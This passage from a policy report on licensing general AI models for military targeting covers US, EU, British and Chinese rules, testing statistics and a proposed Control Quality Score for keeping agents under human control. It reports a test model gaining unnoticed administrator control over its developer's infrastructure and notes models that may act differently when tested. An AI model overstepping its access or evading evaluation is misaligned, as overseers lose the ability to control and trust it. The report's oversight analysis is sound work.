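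The CSIS proposal would bring the most important current use of general AI under review. But senior officials can't review every update to a platform that also handles routine paperwork. A rule could instead cover any function that proposes a target or recommends a weapon. The Marine Corps could then add a reporting form to Maven without a review, but it would need one to put a new model in the targeting screen.

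For now, much of the guidance on these tools comes from targeting doctrine, the military's official procedures for choosing what to attack. The Pentagon revised this doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision describes current practice as human in the loop, where a person initiates actions, and describes a future change to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also refers to "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but provides none.

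A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, which is compatible with a doctrine that plans for a different practice later. A system that initiated attacks on its own while humans monitored it would probably count as an autonomous weapon and need the directive's senior reviews, unless the Pentagon changed the directive first.

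### The rewrite due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. Its directives website still has the January 2023 version, and there is no clear public evidence of a replacement. That suggests a delay but doesn't prove one, because the department may have issued a new version without publishing it, as it did with its new targeting doctrine. A law passed in 2023 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so some members might learn of a new version before the public does.

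Until a new text is public, nobody outside the government can say what the rewrite changes. The main questions are whether it keeps both senior reviews, widens the exemptions or the waiver, and makes targeting software subject to review. An annual review is useful for a technology that changes every few months, but it also gives each administration a yearly opportunity to relax the rules, because the Pentagon can change its own directive without a vote in Congress.

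### The framework of 2024: prohibited and high-impact uses

The American document that came closest to combining licences with prohibitions was the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. The Biden administration issued it in October 2024 with National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), a presidential order on AI. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it covered uses of AI other than in weapons and applied to intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces.

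The framework listed prohibited uses. Several protected civil rights, such as a ban on tracking people solely because they exercised their freedom of speech. Three were directly relevant to military force:

- removing a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons;
- estimating civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and without trained people who could override the estimate;
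- distributing intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader.

The second and third are conditions, because a department could do both things if it tested the system or labelled the report. Only the nuclear rule resembles a true prohibition. Its wording was broad, since "informing" a decision could include judging whether an attack is under way, which a ban on automated launch would not cover. But the rule required only a human in the loop, which can be a formality, as in Lin's example of a leader whose information all comes from the AI.

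A second list named high-impact uses, which departments could permit under conditions. It included using biometric data alone, such as people's faces, to identify them in real time for military action, and labelling someone a suspected terrorist. Before using AI in these ways, a department had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators. It then had to monitor the system and ensure that people could intervene. A department's chief AI officer could waive a requirement for up to a year at a time if, for example, meeting it would seriously impede critical operations.

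The framework came close to a licence because it tied permission to a use, required evidence beforehand and continued to apply after deployment. But each department assessed its own uses and could grant its own waivers. Its list of uses had no separate entry for proposing military targets, although departments could add uses. Anthropic's model was used in Maven while the framework was in force, so the framework did not stop general AI from being used in targeting.

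### Did the June 2026 memorandum end the framework?

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) announced that the new memorandum "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25, which it called outdated and burdened with "ideological mandates". The trade news site ExecutiveGov adds that the rescission extends to "associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework, since it was NSM-25's companion document. A department could still keep similar rules of its own, but the government-wide requirement to follow the framework appears to have ended.

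In their place, the memorandum gives departments a strategy that ExecutiveGov summarises in four pillars. One is to speed up deployment and expand access to frontier models. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy advocacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The memorandum does tell agencies to respect existing law, but that instruction doesn't replace the earlier framework's restrictions on some uses that no statute forbids, such as relying on untested AI to estimate civilian deaths.

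The US defence act for fiscal 2025 partly substitutes for the nuclear rule. It says, as a statement of policy rather than a prohibition, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons.

### The Senate's proposed rules

One president created the 2024 lists and another could end them with a signature. A statute would be harder to remove, and in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on military AI into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. The wording largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it, as reported by Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Under the committee's text, systems would have to

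- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include a way to intervene or shut them down, and fail-safes that allow manual control;
- give the people controlling them enough data to monitor what they are doing;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection;
- comply with international law, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

Record-keeping may be the most useful of these for general AI. Investigators looking into a bad strike could see which model proposed the target, which sources it used and how long the reviewer spent. Recording the "logic" is harder, because the reasons a language model gives for its answer may not be what produced it.

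The committee would also write the existing senior reviews into law. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Congress would be giving this office more work, but Liang notes that the Pentagon has asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. An incident repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they are usually more common than disasters and can reveal a fault before it kills anyone.

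Senator Mark Kelly supplied another phrase in the bill, "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes it as a way to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The phrase can also be read more weakly, because a commander can be responsible for a strike without having had time to judge it beforehand.

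The bill supports military AI. It urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies and largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the bill would also establish a department-wide system for deploying AI agents. Another section would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects "essential warfighter skills", which would help show whether staff could still plan an operation if their AI had to be suspended. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, argue that the Senate's efforts leave important gaps in civilian protection.

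### How the other bills differ

The Senate committee would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The ban would have more legal force than the 2024 framework but would cover less, because it does not mention the actions that inform the decision. Members of both parties sought a similar ban in 2023. On 2 June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill that would also ban using AI to target nuclear weapons, a provision the committee left out.

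Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or to carry out mass surveillance of Americans, and from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. This last rule is stricter than the committee's text, which lets the Pentagon approve lethal autonomous weapons through its reviews. Its effect would depend on what counts as authorisation. If a commander's decision to launch an autonomous drone is enough, the rule might permit most of what the directive already allows.

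The House version gives the Pentagon more discretion. Liang says it would tell the department to update its directive and consider many of the issues in the Senate text, but with fewer specific requirements. It would also set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in development, testing, purchasing and operation. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* adds that the House committee wants a "rapid deployment framework" to speed up security approval for AI models. The incident programme could slow a bad deployment only if its reports reached the people who grant those approvals.

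The difference fits the wider pattern in Field (2026), *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, which finds the House friendlier to industry and innovation and the Senate sometimes more rigid. Elsewhere in the bill, the Senate also penalizes officials who don't meet some of its demands, for example by limiting their travel until they meet set objectives. Similar penalties could strengthen the AI rules, since officials otherwise risk little by missing a deadline for a report or new policy.

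### Where the bill stands

The arguments that delayed the bill had little to do with AI. On 14 July, Senate Democrats blocked debate on their chamber's version, citing the war in Iran and the size of the budget. The House passed its version on 22 July. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports the vote as 216 to 212, while MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports it as 219 to 206. House leaders also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification law to the bill before sending it to the Senate.

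Negotiators then had to write a compromise that both chambers could pass. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged them to include strong limits on military AI. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* reported that by 4 December 2026 the compromise was close to release but had not passed. Her report is about restrictions on chip exports that leaders had agreed to add, so it is unclear from it whether the Senate's rules on military AI survived. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for decades, so a final act is likely, but the ban on AI deciding a nuclear launch was still a proposal in early December.

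### Legal reviews of new weapons

Under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, China and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of its weapons.

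Lawyers reviewing a weapon ask whether treaties ban it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target. For an autonomous weapon, the answer to the last question depends on test results. A drone that distinguishes tanks from buses in a desert may be lawful there and unlawful in a city, so a careful review would approve it only for the conditions in which engineers had tested it.

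The treaty leaves most of the procedure to each state. It does not create an inspector, require states to publish their findings or set an acceptable error rate. Only a minority of parties are known to carry out systematic reviews. The review also covers whether a weapon can be used lawfully, not whether using it is wise, so a model that passes could still escalate a crisis by recommending legal strikes.

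Rosen questions whether Article 36 covers decision-support software. It would if a state took the broader view that a new way of choosing targets is a method of warfare. The state would then have to decide when to repeat its review, because suppliers change general models every few months. States normally review a weapon again after a significant modification, but there is no agreed test for whether a new version of a language model counts as one.

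### The European Union, Britain and China

The EU's AI Act, the most extensive civilian law on AI, does not cover AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor (Article 2(3)). The main reason is that the EU's treaties leave national security to member states and set separate procedures for defence policy.

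The word "exclusively" matters for general AI because the same model can have civilian and military users. A company that sells a model to civilian customers in Europe has to meet the Act's rules for general-purpose models, including documentation and, for the most powerful models, assessment of serious risks. If an army later used the same model, it would benefit indirectly from those assessments, but the Act would not limit what it did with the model. If the army lent a military system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act would cover that use.

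Britain has filled more of the gap with internal policy. In November 2024, its Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a set of rules for dependable AI that covers defence AI generally, including software that is not a weapon. Teams must assess a project's ethical risks, and riskier projects need more senior approval. Each major defence organisation appoints a senior officer responsible for AI. A 2022 policy rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Britain has also promised to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons. JSP 936 covers more types of AI than Directive 3000.09 does, but the ministry reviews its own projects, as the Pentagon does, and "context-appropriate" is about as open to interpretation as the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment".

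China has stated its public position mainly through diplomacy. In a 2022 paper for talks at the United Nations, it divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should ban, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, almost any weapon with an off switch would fall outside the ban. An army would have little reason to want a weapon that met the definition, so China would give up very little by supporting the ban.

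The paper also does not explain how the People's Liberation Army approves a system in practice. China is bound by Article 36, but it does not publish its weapon reviews. Foreign governments therefore cannot tell whether the Chinese military would test a general model before using it to choose targets, or who could refuse to approve it.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who approves | On what evidence | What it bans | What escapes |
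|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Three senior Pentagon officials, twice | Design safeguards and test plans, then test results; legal reviews | No type of weapon | Targeting software, cyber capabilities, many defensive weapons, and weapons with a waiver |
| American framework of 2024 (almost certainly ended in June 2026) | Each department | Risk assessment, realistic tests and monitoring | Removing humans from nuclear decisions; some civil rights abuses | Target proposals, unless a department added them; uses with a waiver |
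| Senate committee text (not law in early December 2026) | The directive's reviewers | Realistic tests, under the Pentagon's test office | Use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch or detonation | AI that selects nuclear targets or advises on nuclear use |
| House text (not law in early December 2026) | The Pentagon, under an updated directive | Mostly for the Pentagon to decide | Depends largely on the updated directive | Whatever the Pentagon leaves out |
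| Article 36 | Each state's own reviewers | Legal analysis of the weapon's expected use | Weapons that international law already forbids | States outside the treaty, and possibly decision-support software |
| EU AI Act | No one, for exclusively military uses | None, for those uses | No exclusively military use | All exclusively military AI |
| British policy | More senior people for riskier projects | Ethical risk assessment and testing | Weapons without "context-appropriate human involvement" | Uses that the ministry judges to have enough human involvement |
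| Chinese position of 2022 | Not public | Not public | Proposes a ban on weapons with five extreme features | Almost any weapon that a person can stop |

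## What would a licence for a general model have to contain?

Directive 3000.09 requires evidence before approval, but its approvals never expire and it does not cover software that proposes targets. A licence would cover such software, and it would lapse on a fixed date or when something important about the system or its use changed.

The licence should cover both the model and the system around it. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes evaluating a "configured system", meaning a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and surroundings. Nobody has validated the method, but the definition suits general models because the danger they pose depends largely on what they are connected to. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency similarly argues that officials should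 accredit models for particular uses instead of declaring them safe for government in general.

### From application to revocation

A licensing procedure could have nine steps:

1. The applicant defines the task, the area, the dates, the types of target and the people who may rely on the output.
2. The applicant fixes the version of the model and lists every tool and data source it can reach.
3. Assessors describe the worst credible failure. Srivastava would have them do this before counting any safeguards, so that a promised safeguard can't make a dangerous use look minor.
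4. Testers try the system in realistic conditions, and then against people who are trying to fool it.
5. Reviewers who don't answer to the programme's managers check the results and repeat some of the tests.
6. The authority sets conditions for operators, including their training, their workload and their access to the original evidence.
7. The unit monitors the system's errors and how often people overrule it.
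8. Operators report incidents and near misses to the authority.
9. A named official can suspend the licence at once, and the authority then restores, narrows or revokes it.

A model's capability level could determine how demanding each step is. For the fourth step, *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that the authority choose the acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions before testing begins, and certify the system only if the upper bound on its failure rate is within that limit. The paper recommends that regulators publish both choices. A military authority might have to keep them secret, but it could still record them in advance so that nobody could relax the standard after a disappointing test.

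Suspension works only if people can still do the job without the model, so the licence should require staff to practise without it.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of cases. The chance that it gets through *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the system still has a 5 percent chance of passing about 3,000 tests in a row. Testers who see 3,000 clean results can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. In general,

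(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The next table applies the rule, assuming that one assessor takes 30 minutes to check each result and works 2,000 hours a year.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Time for one assessor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 4 weeks |
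| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 9 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 750 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 750,000 years |

Ten assessors could finish the work in the second row in a month. Software can score some tests, but someone still has to establish the right answer for each case, which is often the slowest step for military intelligence.

A single failure during testing raises the number of tests needed to show that a system is reliable. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below 5 percent, with 90 percent confidence, takes 45 tests with no failures or 77 with one. For a rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence, one failure raises the number from about 3,000 to about 4,700. The formula assumes that testers chose the number of tests beforehand, so they can't keep testing until the figures look good. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses bounds that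 stay valid when testers check results along the way, but these require modestly more tests. If engineers fix the fault that caused a failure, they change the system, and the earlier results no longer apply to it.

The arithmetic favours licences for bounded uses. Srivastava breaks the expected harm from a failure into three parts:

expected harm per use = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average severity of that harm

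Ordinary tests help to estimate how often a system makes mistakes, and tests of the safeguards help to estimate how often those mistakes go uncaught. Restrictions on area, time and target type limit the damage an uncaught mistake can do. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations a day and testers have shown that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are wrong. It could then make up to one bad recommendation every ten days on average. A reviewer might catch it, and if nobody did, it would damage one place. An authority can reasonably decide whether to accept that risk.

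By contrast, a system that judged each day whether a nuclear attack had begun would raise a false alarm about every three years if it failed once in 1,000 judgements. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in a million would take tests on 3 million realistic crises, and nobody can construct that many or know how leaders would have behaved in them. An average failure rate is also a poor guide when one failure could kill millions of people. Kaur finds that below a certain failure rate, which depends on the testing budget, no ordinary benchmark provides useful evidence of safety. A licence would then have to rest on other kinds of evidence, such as physical barriers, or the use would have to be banned.

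### When the tests stop describing the war

The 3/*n* rule holds only if the test cases are independent and resemble the real ones. If a team tests a targeting model on 3,000 images from 30 places, and the model's errors depend mostly on the place, the team has run closer to 30 independent tests. Thirty tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 10 percent.

A small change in conditions can also undo a lot of testing. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests in open country, and then 5 percent of its work comes from a city where nobody has tested it. The tests cannot rule out that it would fail in every city case, so its overall failure rate could be as high as 5.1 percent, about 50 times the figure the testers reported. *Bounding the Black Box* sensibly proposes certifying the system for the conditions where the results hold and marking the rest as uncertified.

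Enemies make the problem worse because they can choose the cases the model faces. An error that occurs once in 10,000 random images is almost harmless until an enemy discovers a decoy that causes it and builds 500 copies. Some models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, a risk Kaur mentions.

The best response is to put skilled attackers on the testing team. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack method succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones. One failed attempt then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts used to look for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the equivalent rates for a military model. If a method succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe systems, its failure provides no evidence of safety, however high its success rate.

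*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which works out similar bounds for AI agents, describes the main risk of these bounds as people treating them as unconditional safety claims. A licence should therefore print the test conditions beside the failure rate.

### What a model update does to the evidence

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) defines a reliability certificate as valid only for the mix of missions, model versions and system layout used in testing. Such a certificate would have lapsed when the Pentagon replaced Claude inside Maven. It would also lapse if the same model were updated to a new version, even if the supplier described the change as minor.

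| Approach | What it catches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full retesting after each update | New errors anywhere in the licensed use | Cost and delay, which tempt people to skip it |
| Partial retesting | Errors in the parts that the change should affect | A general model can change in unexpected places |
| Automatic expiry | Gradual or unannounced changes, including new enemy tactics | A bad update can run until the expiry date |

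Fully retesting each new version is the clearest way to tell whether the licence should still cover it. But if tests take three months and the supplier releases a new version every three months, soldiers will always be using an outdated model. That isn't necessarily dangerous, since they may know the older version's faults better.

Srivastava's proposal is a form of partial retesting. Each piece of evidence has an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on, and a change to a component voids only the evidence that depends on it. A new map, for example, would void the tests of location accuracy but not those of the password system. This works well for the software around a model but poorly for the model itself, because almost every test result depends on the model. A team that repeats 300 of its 3,000 tests on a new version and finds no failures has shown a failure rate below 1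 in 100 for that version, unless it assumes that the old results still apply.

The three approaches work best together. A new model version should require a full retest for any use in targeting, a change to the surrounding software should require a partial retest, and every licence should expire. An urgent security fix might justify a provisional licence with a lower limit on daily use. These rules require a contract that bars the supplier from changing the model without permission, because a state can't retest after an update it doesn't know about.

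### Nuclear weapons, aircraft and safety cases

American nuclear weapons already operate under something like a licensing system, known as surety. Under its two-person rule, according to the Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety*, at least two certified people who understand the task must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon. The rule works only if each person could recognise a wrong step by the other. U.S. Air Force doctrine describes permissive action links, devices that prevent a crew from arming or firing a weapon until someone enters an authorised code.

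Other safeguards are inside the warhead. Two independent switches called stronglinks keep electrical energy away from the firing system until each receives its own signal. A human must enter one of those signals because the weapon cannot store it. The warhead also has a weaklink, which breaks early in a fire or crash and leaves the warhead unable to detonate.

The design requirements for nuclear weapons allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of premature detonation over a weapon's normal lifetime, and one in a million in an accident. Nobody could demonstrate either figure by running trials, so the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) relies on layers of protection. For work on nuclear explosives, it requires two independent measures, each able to interrupt every credible route to an accidental detonation. Staff should remove a hazard if they can, use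 an engineered barrier if they can't, and rely on procedures only where engineering won't work.

Independent barriers make very low failure rates much easier to demonstrate. If two barriers each fail less than once in 1,000 times and their failures are unrelated, both will fail less than once in a million. Testers could then run about 3,000 trials on each barrier instead of 3 million on the pair. But two language models trained on similar text are likely to make the same mistakes, so a second model that checks the first isn't an independent barrier. A better second barrier would be a simple program that rejects any coordinates outside the licensed area or on a list of hospitals and schools.

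The surety rules also cover what happens after approval. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires the armed services to set procedures for certifying and decertifying equipment, including software. Commanders have to report significant changes in how they plan to use a weapon, so that a safety group can decide whether the changes require a new study. Inspections of nuclear units can be no more than 24 months apart, which would be far too long for general AI. The department's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) extended one of the safety standards to cover unauthorised digital access.

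Surety is a better model for controlling access than for judging advice. A permissive action link can confirm that an order is authentic, but not that it names the right target.

Aviation regulators rank software by the worst effect its failure could have. DO-178C, a standard that American and European regulators accept, has five levels, and software whose failure could bring down an aircraft must meet the strictest. Developers trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and to the tests that check it. They also show that the tests exercise every decision in the code, and people other than the developers check much of the work. After a change, engineers analyse which parts it affects and repeat the relevant checks. Regulators ask for all this because they want catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and testing alone cannot establish a rate that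 low.

A language model has no line of code that makes it ignore ambulances, so an inspector cannot trace that requirement through the program. The aviation method still suits the ordinary software around the model, such as the program that blocks forbidden coordinates. An authority could require the aviation method for such barriers and use statistical tests for the model.

A safety case is more flexible, which suits a technology with no settled checklist. It is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use, in which the developer divides a broad claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. But the people who write a safety case usually want the system approved. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had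 missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe. Independent reviewers of a military AI licence should therefore have to look for evidence against the safety case and report what they looked for.

### A score for human control

Most of a licence's evidence comes from before deployment, but an operator can lose control of a system during a mission. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes the Agentic Military AI Governance Framework to detect and correct this. It applies to AI agents, which plan and take several steps towards a goal. At its centre is the Control Quality Score, a number from 0 to 1 that software recalculates throughout a mission from six measures:

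- how closely the agent's interpretation of an instruction matches what the operator meant;
- how much the agent changes its behaviour after a correction, compared with the change the operator wanted;
- how closely the agent's confidence in key judgments matches the operator's;
- how much remains of its "irreversibility budget", a limit on actions that people cannot undo;
- how recently the agent and operator confirmed that they had the same understanding of the situation;
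- what share of a swarm is responding properly.

After converting each measure to a scale from 0 to 1, the software takes the lowest:

Control Quality Score = min(*n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃, *n*₄, *n*₅, *n*₆)

Five good results can't offset a bad one. With a score above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. Below 0.2, they stop acting on their own and do something safe, such as returning to base. Controls outside the agents enforce these limits, so the agents can't reason their way around them.

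In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones are watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds them false data about a target. The score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells the drones to ignore the target, but one shifts only 40 percent of its sensor time away from it. The six measures are now 0.91, 0.67, 0.58, 0.71, 0.80 and 1.0, so the score is 0.58 and the drones may no longer take irreversible actions. The commander resets the drone's beliefs about the target, and the score eventually recovers to 0.86.

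The example is invented, and there is no public evidence that anyone has tried the framework in the field. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need calibrating, and the example's numbers support this. The remaining irreversibility budget was 0.71 after the reset, so a later score of 0.86 would be possible only if the commander had topped up the budget, a step missing from the example. The thresholds also conflict, because the control panel warns the commander when the remaining budget falls below 0.3, but by then the overall score would already have restricted the agent to protecting itself and holding its position.

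An enemy could also exploit the score by feeding in odd data until the drones stop working. To counter this, Sahoo suggests varying the thresholds and keeping them secret. Operators would also have to manage the extra alerts and checks while fighting.

One part of the framework could be useful without the full score. Sahoo proposes sending agents small, harmless corrections that look like routine orders, to check that the agents still obey. For software that only gives advice, a licence could test the people who review its output in a similar way, by planting errors for them to find.

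### A licence to rank targets

Suppose an army wants a general model to rank enemy vehicles for attack, with a person approving each strike. *Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, a Stanford student policy memo by Solomon, proposes some suitable conditions. A model could help prioritise targets only as decision support, and a designated official would have to approve its output. The memo also proposes tests against planted instructions and corrupted data, records kept for at least five years, and a committee that could suspend or remove systems. An actual licence would need to add numbers and limits to these conditions.

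| Part of the licence | What it might say | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Rank armoured vehicles and artillery seen in drone images of one rural area, for 60 days; no people or buildings | Staff extend the area "temporarily" |
| System | One model version that can read images and reports and write to one list | Someone adds a data source without asking |
| Worst credible failure | The model mistakes a type of civilian vehicle for a military one and repeats the error across the list | Assessors consider only one bad strike |
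| Tests | About 3,000 varied cases with known answers, including decoys and false reports, and no failures | The cases are too alike, or the answers are wrong |
| Independent review | An outside team repeats some tests and can refuse approval | The team depends on the programme for its next contract |
| Operators | At most 100 targets a day; reviewers open the original images and record a reason | Reviewers paste the same reason every time |
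| Monitoring | Planted errors measure how many mistakes reviewers catch | Reviewers learn to recognise the planted ones |
| Incidents | Units report wrong strikes and near misses within a day | Nobody can inspect the site, so errors go unrecorded |
| Suspension and expiry | The duty officer can stop the system; use ends after 60 days unless the authority renews it | Commanders have come to depend on it |

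Under this licence, the model fails when it sends reviewers a civilian vehicle as a target. Over 60 days it could rank 6,000 vehicles. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the highest that the tests allow, six of them would be civilian. If reviewers caught 90 percent of those errors, the army would expect to strike a civilian vehicle about once in 100 days. At 1,000 targets a day, with hurried reviewers catching half the errors, it would strike 30 in 60 days. The limit on daily targets matters as much as the model's accuracy, and commanders can easily raise it during an offensive. The software should enforce the limit, and only the licensing authority should be able to change it.

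The army would also have to show that reviewers catch 90 percent of errors. By the 3/*n* rule, if a team catches all of 30 planted errors, we can be 95 percent confident that it misses no more than about 10 percent. This test takes days, far less time than testing the model. Planting errors in a live system is dangerous because a fake target could lead to a real strike. The test should run on a copy of the system first, and any later test on the live system would need a safeguard that blocks the order if a reviewer approves a planted error.

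Even these tests may overstate how well reviewers will perform in a campaign. Reviewers will probably be more careful in a trial than in the sixth week of fighting, and finding a planted truck is easier than questioning a target that a senior commander wants to hit. The authority should compare the time reviewers spend on each target during a campaign, and the share they reject, with the figures from the trial. If a reviewer spent ten minutes per target in the trial and now spends 20 seconds, the review no longer meets the conditions the authority approved.

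The licence would probably be most at risk of becoming a formality at renewal. After 60 days, the unit would have organised its work around the list, and the enemy would have had time to learn what fools the model. A renewal based on the original tests would miss what the enemy had learned, so the authority should require new cases from the current campaign. The hardest cases to obtain would be strikes on vehicles that turned out to be civilian, because the army would often have to send someone to check.

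## How could capability levels decide what is permitted?

The licence procedure tests one version of a model in one use. Before that test, the model's capability level could determine whether it is eligible for that use and how much evidence the authority should demand.

A model can be too weak or too capable for a military use. One that often mistakes ambulances for armoured vehicles is too weak to rank targets, so the authority needs to set a minimum level of reliability. One that can plan for hours, operate other software and break into computers may be too capable to connect safely, however well it ranks targets, because it could reach systems that nobody meant to give it access to. The authority therefore also needs to set a maximum level of capability. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that an experimental version of OpenAI's GPT-6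 Astra gained administrator-level control over parts of the company's own infrastructure during internal tests, and that staff did not notice immediately. A weaker model would probably have lacked the skill to gain that control.

The two limits need different tests. For a minimum, testers should measure how well the model usually performs, in the version that troops will use. For a maximum, they should look for the most it can do, with its safeguards off and plenty of computing time. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, gives both kinds of figure. On ten long hacking scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59 percent, but it succeeded at least once on nine of them. An authority that wants a dependable hacking tool should use the average, while one that wants to keep a hacker off its network should assume the model can manage all nine.

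Safeguards widen the gap between the two measurements. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes an OpenAI test on recent browser flaws. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, ran its own code in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI made the new model refuse more requests by default, so it is less useful than the old one for permitted security work. The new model is therefore more likely to exceed a maximum set for that work, but also more likely to fall short of a minimum.

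### What the scales measure

| Scale | What it measures | Could it set a minimum? | Could it set a maximum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations that went into training | No | Only as a signal that a model needs testing |
| General benchmarks | Average score on many kinds of task | Weakly | Weakly |
| Length of task | The longest job a model can finish alone | Only for agents | Yes, for agents with access to other software |
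| Dangerous-capability thresholds | Ability to do a specific kind of harm | No | Yes, for that kind of harm |
| Military task tests | Performance on the job itself | Yes | Partly |

Governments have used training compute to set thresholds because it is easy to count. A 2023 executive order by President Biden, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, uses the same figure. But compute is a poor guide to military danger. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) points out that Ukrainian forces use models about 1,000 times smaller than the smallest large language models, on hardware about 14 times less powerful than one of NVIDIA's advanced AI chips.

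Those models are narrow, so the example is better evidence of which weapons a compute threshold would miss than of how to rank general models. A bigger problem for general models is that the threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. At the slowest rate of improvement that Barnett cites, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026, far below the threshold.

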